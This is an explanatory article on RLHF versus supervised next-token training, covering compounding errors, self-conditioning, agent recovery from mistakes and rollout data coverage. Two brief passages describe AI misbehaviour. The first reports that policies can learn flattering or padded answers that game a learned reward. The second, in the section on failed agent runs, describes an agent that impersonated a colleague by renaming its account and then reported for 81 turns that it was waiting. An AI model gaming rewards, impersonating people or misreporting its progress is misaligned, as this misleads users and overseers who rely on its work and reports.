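# Reinforcement learning from human feedback versus supervised next-token training: data coverage, recovery from errors and the cost of rollouts

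## What does each method train on?

Supervised next-token training and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to train a language model, a program that assigns probabilities to text. In supervised training, the model learns to continue text that someone else wrote. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own text, a scoring procedure grades it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. Developers usually use both, starting with supervised training. The two methods train the model on different text, which may affect how well it recovers from its own mistakes and certainly affects the cost of training.

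A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, the software draws one token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The prompt plus the tokens written so far make up the prefix. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, put this in the vocabulary of RL: the prefix is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is a policy, a rule that gives each prefix a probability distribution over next tokens. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product over positions,

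$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$ and $\theta$ for the numbers inside the model that training adjusts.

### Next-token loss and teacher forcing

At each position of an example text, supervised training takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and charges minus its logarithm. This is the cross-entropy loss. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs about 0.7, and 0.01 costs about 4.6. Summed over a response and averaged over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with example responses $y^\star$, the loss is

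$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^\star)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y^\star_t\mid x,y^\star_{<t})\Big].$$

Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) use the same next-token loss on different data. Pretraining uses raw text from the web, books and code, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on post-training. SFT uses a much smaller set of prompts with example responses, which teaches a model that only continues documents to answer questions.

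The example $y^\star$ appears twice in the formula, once as the target and once as the prefix. At position 50 the model sees the example's first 49 tokens, even if it would have written something else at position 3. This is called teacher forcing, which Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, credit to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser. When the model is used, it has to continue from its own output instead. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, complain that critics of language models often conflate these two phases, though each can fail in its own way.

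Conditioning on the example's own prefix has practical advantages. It is fast because the whole example is available beforehand, so a single pass through the network trains every position at once, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out, without generating any text. It also avoids feeding an untrained model its own tokens, which are close to random. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) warns that doing so early on could make learning very slow.

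A demonstration supplies the right next token only for its own prefixes. Take the prompt 17 × 24, with the demonstration "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408". If the model instead writes "17 × 20 = 360", the demonstration contains no continuation of that line. Scheduled sampling tries to do without one. It randomly replaces some of the true tokens in the prefix with the model's own, but the target remains the demonstration's next token, as *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) explains. If 360 replaces 340 in both places, the target after "360 + 68 =" is still 408, and the model learns a false sum.

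Yang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of Transformer (the standard language-model architecture), that in the worst case no method of learning from complete worked solutions needs substantially fewer examples than teacher forcing. Their result assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces every demonstration exactly. It does not cover what an imperfect model does after an error, or whether small errors then accumulate.

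### RLHF step by step

The standard recipe comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. They began with SFT on some 13,000 training prompts, using demonstrations written by about 40 contractors.

Next they sampled responses from the models they had trained so far, mostly the supervised ones, and asked the contractors to rank the responses. Each ranking covered four to nine responses to one prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. This dataset had 33,000 prompts. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the comparisons are fairly noisy.

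The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, $r_\phi(x,y)$. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a person prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

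Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance and one that leads by 3 about 95%. Fitting minimises $-\log\sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other. Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

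In the last step the model answers fresh prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and RL adjusts the policy to maximise

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big].$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the SFT model. The second term, averaged over the model's own responses, is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy and that copy, so it penalizes the policy for drifting from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that this penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

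The difference that matters most here sits in the subscripts of the two expectations. In $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ the response comes from the dataset, and so does every prefix. In $J$ the response comes from $\pi_\theta$, and the model has written every prefix after the prompt, mistakes included. The mathematics is otherwise closer than the two names suggest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematical language model, writes SFT and several RL methods as one gradient. Leaving out a division by response length, it is

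$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{source}}\Big[\sum_t c_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

SFT trains on text from the dataset, and the coefficient $c_t$ is always 1. RL trains on text the model generates, and $c_t$ depends on the reward and can be negative. The coefficient has to vary in RL because the model's text may be bad, and imitating all of it with weight 1 would teach the model nothing useful.

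Zhao and colleagues classify training solely by where the text comes from. Training is on-policy if it uses rollouts, which are complete responses sampled from the current model, and off-policy if the text comes from anywhere else: human authors, a stronger model, or an earlier version of the same model. The distinction between online and offline RL is slightly different, since it depends on whether new data keep arriving during training. In practice, "current" is used loosely, because many systems make several updates on one batch of rollouts before sampling again.

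### Turning scores into updates

A reward model scores finished text, but gradients cannot pass from the score back through the sampling because tokens are discrete. Policy-gradient methods therefore use trial and error. They raise the probability of the tokens in a response that scored higher than expected and reduce it for one that scored lower. The difference between the actual and expected reward is the advantage, which takes the place of $c_t$ above. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which an additional network, the value model, learns to predict the expected reward.

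*DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper variant, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It drops the value model, samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

In the basic form of GRPO, every token of response $i$ gets the same advantage. GRPO saves memory, but according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it often runs with far more responses per prompt than PPO, because a response's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the others in its group. DeepSeekMath used 64 responses per question. When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update.

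Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips both the reward model and the sampling loop. They start from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving this for the reward gives $\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and that term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to response $y$. This quantity plays the part of the reward, and the loss is

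$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

The pairs typically come from the SFT model, so they contain the kinds of mistakes the model makes at the start of training. But the set stays fixed while the policy changes, which makes ordinary DPO off-policy.

The reward can also come from a check instead of a fitted model. For this kind of verifiable reward, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code against tests. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines $R_i$ as 1 if the answer matches and 0 otherwise. The training loop is the same as in RLHF, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10*, but nobody has to collect comparisons.

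A learned reward only approximates what people want, and a policy that optimises it hard enough may produce long or flattering answers that score well but serve users badly. A check is much harder to exploit in this way, and several recent recipes that rely on checks, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the KL penalty. But a check exists only where a program can recognise success, which excludes most questions of tone, tact or judgment. A study's subject matter also does not determine which kind of reward it used. DeepSeekMath, for example, trained on mathematics problems with a learned reward model, which it had fitted to judgments of whether answers were correct.

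### What each method learns from "17 × 20 = 360"

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a demonstration containing "17 × 20 = 340" raises the probability of 340 after "17 × 20 =", which leaves less probability for wrong answers such as 360. But no term in the loss has 360 in its prefix, so if the model writes 360 anyway, what it writes next depends on how it generalises from other text, such as corrections in its pretraining data.

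Suppose GRPO with a verifiable reward samples four rollouts for the same prompt. Two receive a reward of 1 and two receive 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 17 × 20 = 360, 17 × 4 = 68, 360 + 68 = 428 | 0 | −1 |
| 17 × 20 = 360, 17 × 4 = 68, 360 + 68 = 428 | 0 | −1 |
| 17 × 20 = 360, no, 17 × 2 = 34, so 340, 17 × 4 = 68, 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1 |

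Three of the rollouts contain the prefix "17 × 20 = 360". After that prefix, the update makes the correction "no, 17 × 2 = 34" more likely and continuing without a correction less likely. The model is therefore training on an off-path prefix, which it generated itself and which does not appear in the demonstrations. The update is also crude. The tokens of "360 + 68 = 428" lose probability even though the sum is correct, and the last rollout raises the probability of the wrong 360, though the two failures outweigh this. *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes the same problem with a model that answers 21 to an arithmetic question. In RL, the model learns from the reward that the rollout failed but not at which step.

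The correction also has to appear in a rollout before RL can reinforce it. Without the last rollout, the update would only make 360 and what followed it less likely, and the model would have no example of a better way to continue from 360. If all four rollouts had ended in 428, the model would have learned nothing from them.

RLHF works the same way, except that the scores come from the reward model, so the result depends on whether that model penalises the error. If the labellers tended to favour tidy answers, the reward model could well rank a tidy response that gives the wrong answer, 428, above a messy one that corrects itself and reaches 408. Training would then discourage the correction.

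DPO trains on the wrong prefix only if a stored pair contains it. A pair that prefers the first rollout to the second trains the model to favour 340 over 360, but not to recover from the error. A pair that prefers the corrected rollout to an uncorrected one would train recovery. The stored pairs are fixed, so they don't include any new mistake the model later develops, such as 17 × 4 = 78.

These methods differ in whose text they train on and in how much text each piece of feedback covers. On-policy distillation trains a model on its own rollouts, using a stronger model's next-token probabilities as feedback at every position.

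| Who wrote the training text | Feedback on every token | Feedback on whole responses |
|---|---|---|
| An external source or an earlier model | SFT | DPO on a fixed set of pairs |
| The current model | On-policy distillation | RLHF; RL with a verifiable reward |

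## Do small errors grow once a model leaves the demonstrated path?

Supervised fine-tuning gives a model no practice at continuing from an error such as "17 × 20 = 360". This gap wastes only a few tokens if the model usually recovers from such errors. But if each error makes the next more likely, even a tiny error rate can ruin a long response, a problem known as compounding error. People who train robots and self-driving cars encountered it long before language models existed. When a car drifts slightly towards the verge, its camera shows a view that is missing from recordings of good drivers, so the steering gets a little worse and the car drifts further.

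### The quadratic worst case

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict an expert's next action from recorded demonstrations. Next-token training is behaviour cloning in which the actions are tokens. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss from behaviour cloning can grow with the square of the task's length. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates that result and offers a remedy.

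The argument is short. Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and each bad token costs at most 1. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert at position $t$ when it continues the expert's own prefix, and let $\epsilon$ be the average of these probabilities. The learner's first error can come at position $t$ only if it has matched the expert until then. It is therefore still on the demonstrated path, and the chance of a first error there is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that error, nothing in its training limits what it does. At worst it gets that token and all the remaining ones wrong, $T-t+1$ in total. Adding up over positions gives

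$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\;=\;T^2\epsilon .$$

Length enters twice, because a longer response has more places for a first error and more text left to spoil after it.

Some problems really are this bad. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen, from 2006, in which a learner errs with probability $\epsilon$ after a correct prefix. When it runs on its own output, it makes on average

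$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

mistakes. For $\epsilon=0.001$ and $T=1{,}000$ that is about 284 mistakes, where correct prefixes throughout would have led to one.

### DAgger and the cost of a single mistake

The remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Its first round is ordinary behaviour cloning. In each later round, the learner acts, and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would take there. The learner then retrains on all the data collected so far. If the learner has written "17 × 20 = 360", the expert supplies the next token for that prefix, perhaps "no". Scheduled sampling can teach false arithmetic because it has no expert to do this.

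DAgger measures errors on the learner's own states, which allows a better bound. The proof considers responses that the learner begins and the expert finishes. Moving the handover one token later means the learner writes one more token, and on average it departs from the expert there with probability $\epsilon$. If the expert takes over immediately afterwards, a departure adds at most $u$ to the total cost. Moving the handover from the beginning of the response to the end takes $T$ such steps, so the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$.

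If $u$ does not depend on length, the loss grows only in proportion to $T$. Ross and colleagues point out that this happens when the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps. If a single mistake cannot be corrected, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the same quantity in terms of reward and call it the recoverability parameter:

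$$\mu=\max_{x,a,t}\Big(Q^{\star}_t\big(x,\pi^\star(x)\big)-Q^{\star}_t(x,a)\Big)_+ .$$

Here $Q^\star_t(x,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $x$ at step $t$ and then following the expert $\pi^\star$. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. In the multiplication example, with a reward for the final answer alone, the token 360 barely reduces the expected reward, since an expert could correct it in the next line. A wrong digit at the end, with no room left for a correction, loses the whole reward. Because $\mu$ is a maximum, that one position is enough to make it large.

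The parameter $\mu$ describes what an expert could repair, so a model trained only on flawless demonstrations may still fail to make the repair even where $\mu$ is small. DAgger addresses this by collecting corrections from the expert during training, which is expensive when the expert is a person. On-policy distillation, its closest counterpart for language models, uses a stronger model as the expert.

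Suppose a model writing $T$ tokens has a probability $\epsilon = 0.001$ of making an error at each token while it is on path. If it can't recover, every token from the first error onwards counts as off path, and the expected number of such tokens is $T-\frac{1-\epsilon}{\epsilon}\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^T\big)$. If it can recover, each error takes it off path for about five tokens, after which it writes as well as if the error had never happened.

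| Response length | Tokens off path, no recovery | Tokens off path, recovery in five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 368 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 9,001 | 50 |

When a response lengthens from 100 to 1,000 tokens, the damage grows by a factor of 75 in the middle column and 10 in the last. At 1,000 tokens, the general bound $T^2\epsilon$ equals 1,000, the full length of the response, so it overstates the damage even without recovery.

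### When the quadratic penalty disappears

All of this takes the error rate $\epsilon$ as given. Foster and colleagues ask how low the error rate gets when a learner trains on $n$ complete demonstrations, and the answer removes much of the problem. Their main result rests on these assumptions:

- The learner minimises the log loss, the same cross-entropy loss that language models use.
- The same parameters serve every position, as they do in a Transformer.
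- The set of policies $\Pi$ from which training chooses contains the expert.
- The expert is deterministic, so it always continues a given prefix in the same way.

Write $R$ for the largest total reward a response can earn and $C=\log|\Pi|$ for the complexity of the set of policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ then satisfies

$$J(\pi^\star)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\big(C+\log(2/\delta)\big)}{n},$$

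where $J$ is the expected reward. Length does not appear, except through $R$.

The proof uses the probability that the learner and the expert disagree anywhere in a response. They write identical text up to their first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether the learner is tested on the expert's prefixes or its own. Demonstrations alone are therefore enough to estimate how often the learner will leave the demonstrated path. Leaving it lowers the reward by at most $R$, and fitting $n$ whole demonstrations with log loss reduces the probability of leaving it to the order of $C/n$.

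This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell. If the chance of an error somewhere in a response is about $C/n$, the error rate per token is about $C/(nT)$, and their formula $T^2\epsilon$ gives $CT/n$, which is linear in length. At an error rate of 0.001 per token, 63% of 1,000-token responses contain an error. Under these assumptions, a model with that error rate has been trained on too few demonstrations.

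The bounds depend on the assumptions. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. $C_1$ is the complexity of the policy at a single position, and $\tilde\mu$ is a version of the recoverability parameter that also counts actions better than the expert's.

| Expert and learner | One reward per response, at most $R$ | A reward of up to 1 per token |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic expert, shared parameters | $RC/n$ | $TC/n$ |
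| Deterministic expert, separate parameters at each position | $TRC_1/n$ | $T^2C_1/n$ |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters, worst case | $R\sqrt{C/n}$ | $T\sqrt{C/n}$ |
| Stochastic expert, shared parameters, recoverable mistakes | not applicable | $\tilde\mu\sqrt{TC/n}+TC/n$ |

People are stochastic experts, since they continue the same sentence in many ways. With a reward for every token, the number of demonstrations needed for a given total loss again grows with $T^2$, and Foster and colleagues prove that no imitation method can avoid this in general. If mistakes are recoverable, the number grows only linearly. With a single reward for the whole response, which is how RLHF and most verifiable rewards work, the number doesn't depend on length, even for stochastic experts. Learning from them is still slower than learning from deterministic experts, because halving the loss takes four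 times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many.

Foster and colleagues also compare behaviour cloning with online imitation, in which the learner can query the expert on the states it reaches, as in DAgger. For deterministic experts with per-token rewards, they construct problems on which every method, online or offline, loses at least on the order of $T/n$, even with $\mu=1$. Online imitation therefore has no general advantage when the learner shares parameters across positions and can represent the expert, though it can still do better on particular problems. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is very complicated but a poor first move is easy to fix. DAgger needs far fewer demonstrations there because it can learn the fix and skip the complicated move, which a cloning algorithm has to learn.

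Foster and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the theory. On a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between imitator and expert did not widen as episodes lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. The gap did widen with length in the one language-like test, where a small Transformer learned from another of the same design to close nested brackets in the right order. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires a more complex policy as sequences get longer, and they show that the expert network's weights also get larger with length. This evidence is indirect, so compounding errors could still explain some of the widening.

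### When the model cannot represent the expert

For language, the assumption that the model can represent the expert is the hardest to accept. A small model trained on a large model's output may lack the capacity to match it, and any model trained on the whole web may lack the capacity to match all that text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) study this case, which statisticians call misspecification, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*.

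Rohatgi and colleagues compare the learned distribution over whole responses with the expert's by Hellinger distance $D$, which is zero when the two are identical. If every response gets a score between 0 and 1, the learned model's average score falls short of the expert's by at most $D$. For responses of $T$ tokens, they construct cases in which the best model in the class has $D^2=d^2$, but next-token training picks one whose $D^2$ is of order $d^2T$, however much data it has. With $d=0.01$, $T=1{,}000$ and constants ignored, the most the average score can fall short by rises from 0.01 to about 0.32.

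One model might copy the expert perfectly except on one response in 10,000, where it gives every correct token a tiny probability. Another might be very slightly wrong everywhere. Log loss penalizes tiny probabilities so heavily that the second model can have the lower loss, even though its small errors add up over a long response and the first model's rare failures do not.

Better losses only partly solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that works through a sum of per-position losses can multiply the best model's error by a factor of order $T$, and the proof also covers some online imitation methods. They acknowledge that in the example behind the proof, the best model's error is only $2^{-T}$, so even $T$ times as much is negligible at any realistic length. An estimator that compares the probabilities of entire responses avoids the growth, but nobody knows how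 to run it efficiently on a large model. Rohatgi and colleagues also show, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can completely remove the growth with length, even for a simple class of linear models.

The theory therefore does not settle whether errors compound in language models. It also has little bearing on RL, because it concerns learning from an expert's demonstrations, and a reward provides information that those demonstrations lack.

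### Do a model's own errors make it err more?

Exposure bias is the usual name for the mismatch between training, where a model continues correct prefixes, and use, where it continues text it wrote itself. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a position paper, expresses a common view of its effect, that under ordinary SFT "the model never learns to recover from failure". "Never" is too strong, since pretraining text contains many examples of people correcting themselves. A proper test of the effect has to vary only the errors in the prefix.

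Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a task designed to need no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns numbers between −99 and 99 to five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models, from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

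To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, so length alone had little effect on them, but their accuracy also dropped when the history was full of errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. They suggest that training a model to produce likely continuations makes it more likely to follow a history of mistakes with more mistakes.

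Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, found the same pattern with a different method. Across more than 50 models and six tasks with long answers, about half of the later items were correct once 15% of the earlier ones were wrong. Hard questions alone could produce that correlation, so they then had models write the complement of a DNA sequence (A for T and C for G), where the right answer for each item doesn't depend on the model's earlier answers. They changed correct items in a model's answer to wrong ones, or wrong items to correct ones, and had the model write the next item again.

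Corrupting the prefix increased errors, and repairing it reduced them by a smaller amount. Errors anywhere in the answer had about twice the effect of errors among the last ten items. Length also had an effect of its own, 95% of which had appeared by about 67 items. Amit and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of the rest of an answer depends more on earlier errors than on length.

Models that reason before they answer behave differently. Sinha and colleagues repeated their test on Qwen3 with thinking switched on, so that the model wrote out its reasoning before each reply. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may be the reason, since Qwen's developers used it to train the thinking mode, with a mix of verifiable and learned rewards. But the model may also be working out each turn afresh, because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns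 and the new reasoning rarely refers to previous answers. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

Other results in the same paper favour the second one. Models without thinking also performed better when Sinha and colleagues cut old turns out of the prompt, which involves no training. Asking models to check their previous total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled the context, and the Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing because they also made mistakes in the checks.

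Deleting history has limited use because most tasks depend on what came before. *LEAD* (2026), a method for long reasoning tasks, splits a task into pieces to keep errors from spreading, but leaves enough context in each piece for the model to correct mistakes. A later study on the same Qwen3 models, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), also suggests that carried-over information is the weak spot. Inserted blocks of text hurt the model's ability to keep a counter, which it had to write down and read back at each step, far more than its handling of the current item.

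The importance of self-conditioning outside such exercises is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read other people's notes on failed runs by AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. They roughly estimated that something similar had happened in 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of research questions, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on a set of simulated household chores.

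### Must accuracy fall exponentially with length?

The best-known pessimistic argument comes from a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun, which included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token is right with probability $p$, a response of $t$ tokens is right with probability $p^t$, which shrinks exponentially as $t$ grows. Sinha and colleagues note that the formula assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that the model never corrects itself.

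Even if both hold, a model can still produce long responses without errors if its error rate per token is low enough. The length at which half of all responses are free of errors is $\ln 0.5/\ln p$. That is 693 tokens for $p=0.999$ and 6,931 for $p=0.9999$, so cutting the error rate tenfold makes this length about ten times greater. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a language model carried out MD5, a checksum algorithm in which one wrong step spoils the result, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. It did so reliably because the software sampled each basic operation several times and compared the results, which lowers the error rate without requiring the model to recover from mistakes.

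Self-conditioning breaks the first assumption and worsens the damage after the first error. It does not lower $p^t$, because the chance of an error-free response depends only on how the model behaves after error-free prefixes.

The second assumption matters most. If the model that errs once in 1,000 tokens also has a one-in-five chance per token of getting back on path, the probability that it is off path at any given token levels off at $0.001/(0.001+0.2)$, or about 0.5%, no matter how long the response is. Only 37% of its 1,000-token responses contain no error, as the formula predicts, but 99.5% of them end on path.

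If some errors are fatal, meaning the model can't repair them, accuracy still decays exponentially with length, but at the rate of fatal errors, which may be far below the overall error rate. Suppose a model makes one error per 1,000 tokens and one error in 100 is fatal. The fatal rate is then 1 in 100,000 tokens, so about 99% of responses have no fatal error after 1,000 tokens, 90% after 10,000 and 37% after 100,000.

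Real systems vary widely in how often they recover from errors. In *GTAGym* (2026), a study of agents that play video games, the agents recovered from 179 of 565 first errors (32%) within ten decisions. Recordings that ended too soon to tell counted as failures, so the true rate may be higher. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports on 727 agent runs that contained errors. The agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, compared with 20.6% where they recovered from none and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. Easier tasks probably explain part of that difference. Still, the low completion rate after partial recovery suggests that one unrepaired error can make a run fail.

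The same study offers some evidence that errors do not simply compound. Agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of those of a different type. Having a corrected mistake in the context may therefore help, even though an uncorrected one does harm.

Recovery looks much worse in failed runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The typical fault occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, evidence in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. One agent needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns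 that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures cannot be used to estimate how often agents recover overall. In these failures, the information the agent needed was usually available, but the agent did not use it. An agent could in principle learn to use such information. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that operate a computer's screen and keyboard, which tended not to repair mistakes on their own and could not do it well.

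Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of task agents complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. A steadily falling error rate would produce the same trend under the formula $p^t$, so the trend alone does not prove that agents recover better from errors.

### Can a model take back what it has written?

A more basic objection to recovery in text is that a language model can only append tokens. A car that has drifted can steer back to the middle of the road, and then its situation is the same as if it had never drifted. But once a language model has written "17 × 20 = 360", those tokens remain in every later prefix, so it can never return to a prefix from the demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues build this into their formal model of text generation, in which each new state is the old state plus one token.

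The objection is right about the prefix, but a reward rarely depends on the prefix matching a demonstration. The continuation "no, 17 × 2 = 34, so 340" leaves the error in the text but still leads to 408. A check of the final answer would give it full marks, and a human reader may not mind the error. The error matters if later text can't cancel its effect, which depends on the task. Later text can usually fix a mistake in an essay or a calculation, but not in a DNA sequence that must be correct letter by letter, because the correction would itself be an error. It also can't reverse a payment. In Wang and colleagues' sample, returning the agent's own state to a point just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

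Reasoning models loosen the restriction further. They make and retract mistakes in a draft, so the answer the user sees need not contain them. If the software deletes the draft before the next turn, the mistakes are also removed from the prefix.

A model that can retract an error may still fail to notice it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, reports that models asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback do not reliably become more accurate and sometimes become less so. It also cites a comparison in which GPT-3.5, with 66% of its answers right, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a stronger model with 94% right corrected only 16.7%. The stronger model's few errors may have been harder to correct. Feedback from a tool, such as a failed test, makes an error much easier to spot than rereading does.

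It is also unclear whether an error still harms the model's later output once it has been corrected. Sinha and colleagues and Amit and colleagues both left the wrong items in the prefix uncorrected, as though they were right. If the error were followed by "no, that should be 340", the model might continue the text as if a careful writer had produced it. This probably depends on how often corrections led to good results in its training data or its own rewarded rollouts.

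## How does RL enlarge the data a model learns from?

Supervised training reuses the same demonstrations on every pass, while RL generates new rollouts each time. RL therefore adds prefixes that the demonstrations lack, examples of failure, and, if a reward model scores the responses, a label for any response the policy can generate.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, and a typical response is 200 tokens long. For SFT, people write one demonstration per prompt. For RL, the model writes 16 rollouts per prompt on each of five passes, and the share of rollouts that succeed rises steadily from 40% on the first pass to 60% on the last.

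| | SFT, five passes | RL, first pass | RL, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different responses | 10,000 | up to 160,000 | up to 800,000 |
| Different prefixes | up to 2 million | up to 32 million | up to 160 million |
| Scored failures | 0 | 96,000 | 400,000 |

The true counts are lower because rollouts share openings and are sometimes identical. The amount of human-supplied data doesn't grow. A checker needs 10,000 known answers, and a reward model fitted to, say, 10,000 comparisons can score all 800,000 rollouts. Each rollout also provides less information than a demonstration. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, while a demonstration supplies a correct token at each of 200 positions.

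### New prefixes

Zhao and colleagues borrow a measure from RL theory called state occupancy, the share of its writing that a policy spends at each prefix $s$:

$$d_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\frac{1}{T(y)}\sum_{t=1}^{T(y)}\mathbf{1}\{(x,y_{<t})=s\}\Big],$$

where $T(y)$ is the length of the response and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A simple measure of state coverage is the total occupancy of all the prefixes in the training data.

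By this measure, demonstrations cover few of the prefixes a model visits. If a model that has matched the demonstration so far matches the next token with probability 0.95, it visits about 20 demonstrated prefixes in a 200-token response, so the coverage is about 10%. This figure overstates the gap, because many departures only reword the demonstration and a network generalises from one prefix to similar ones.

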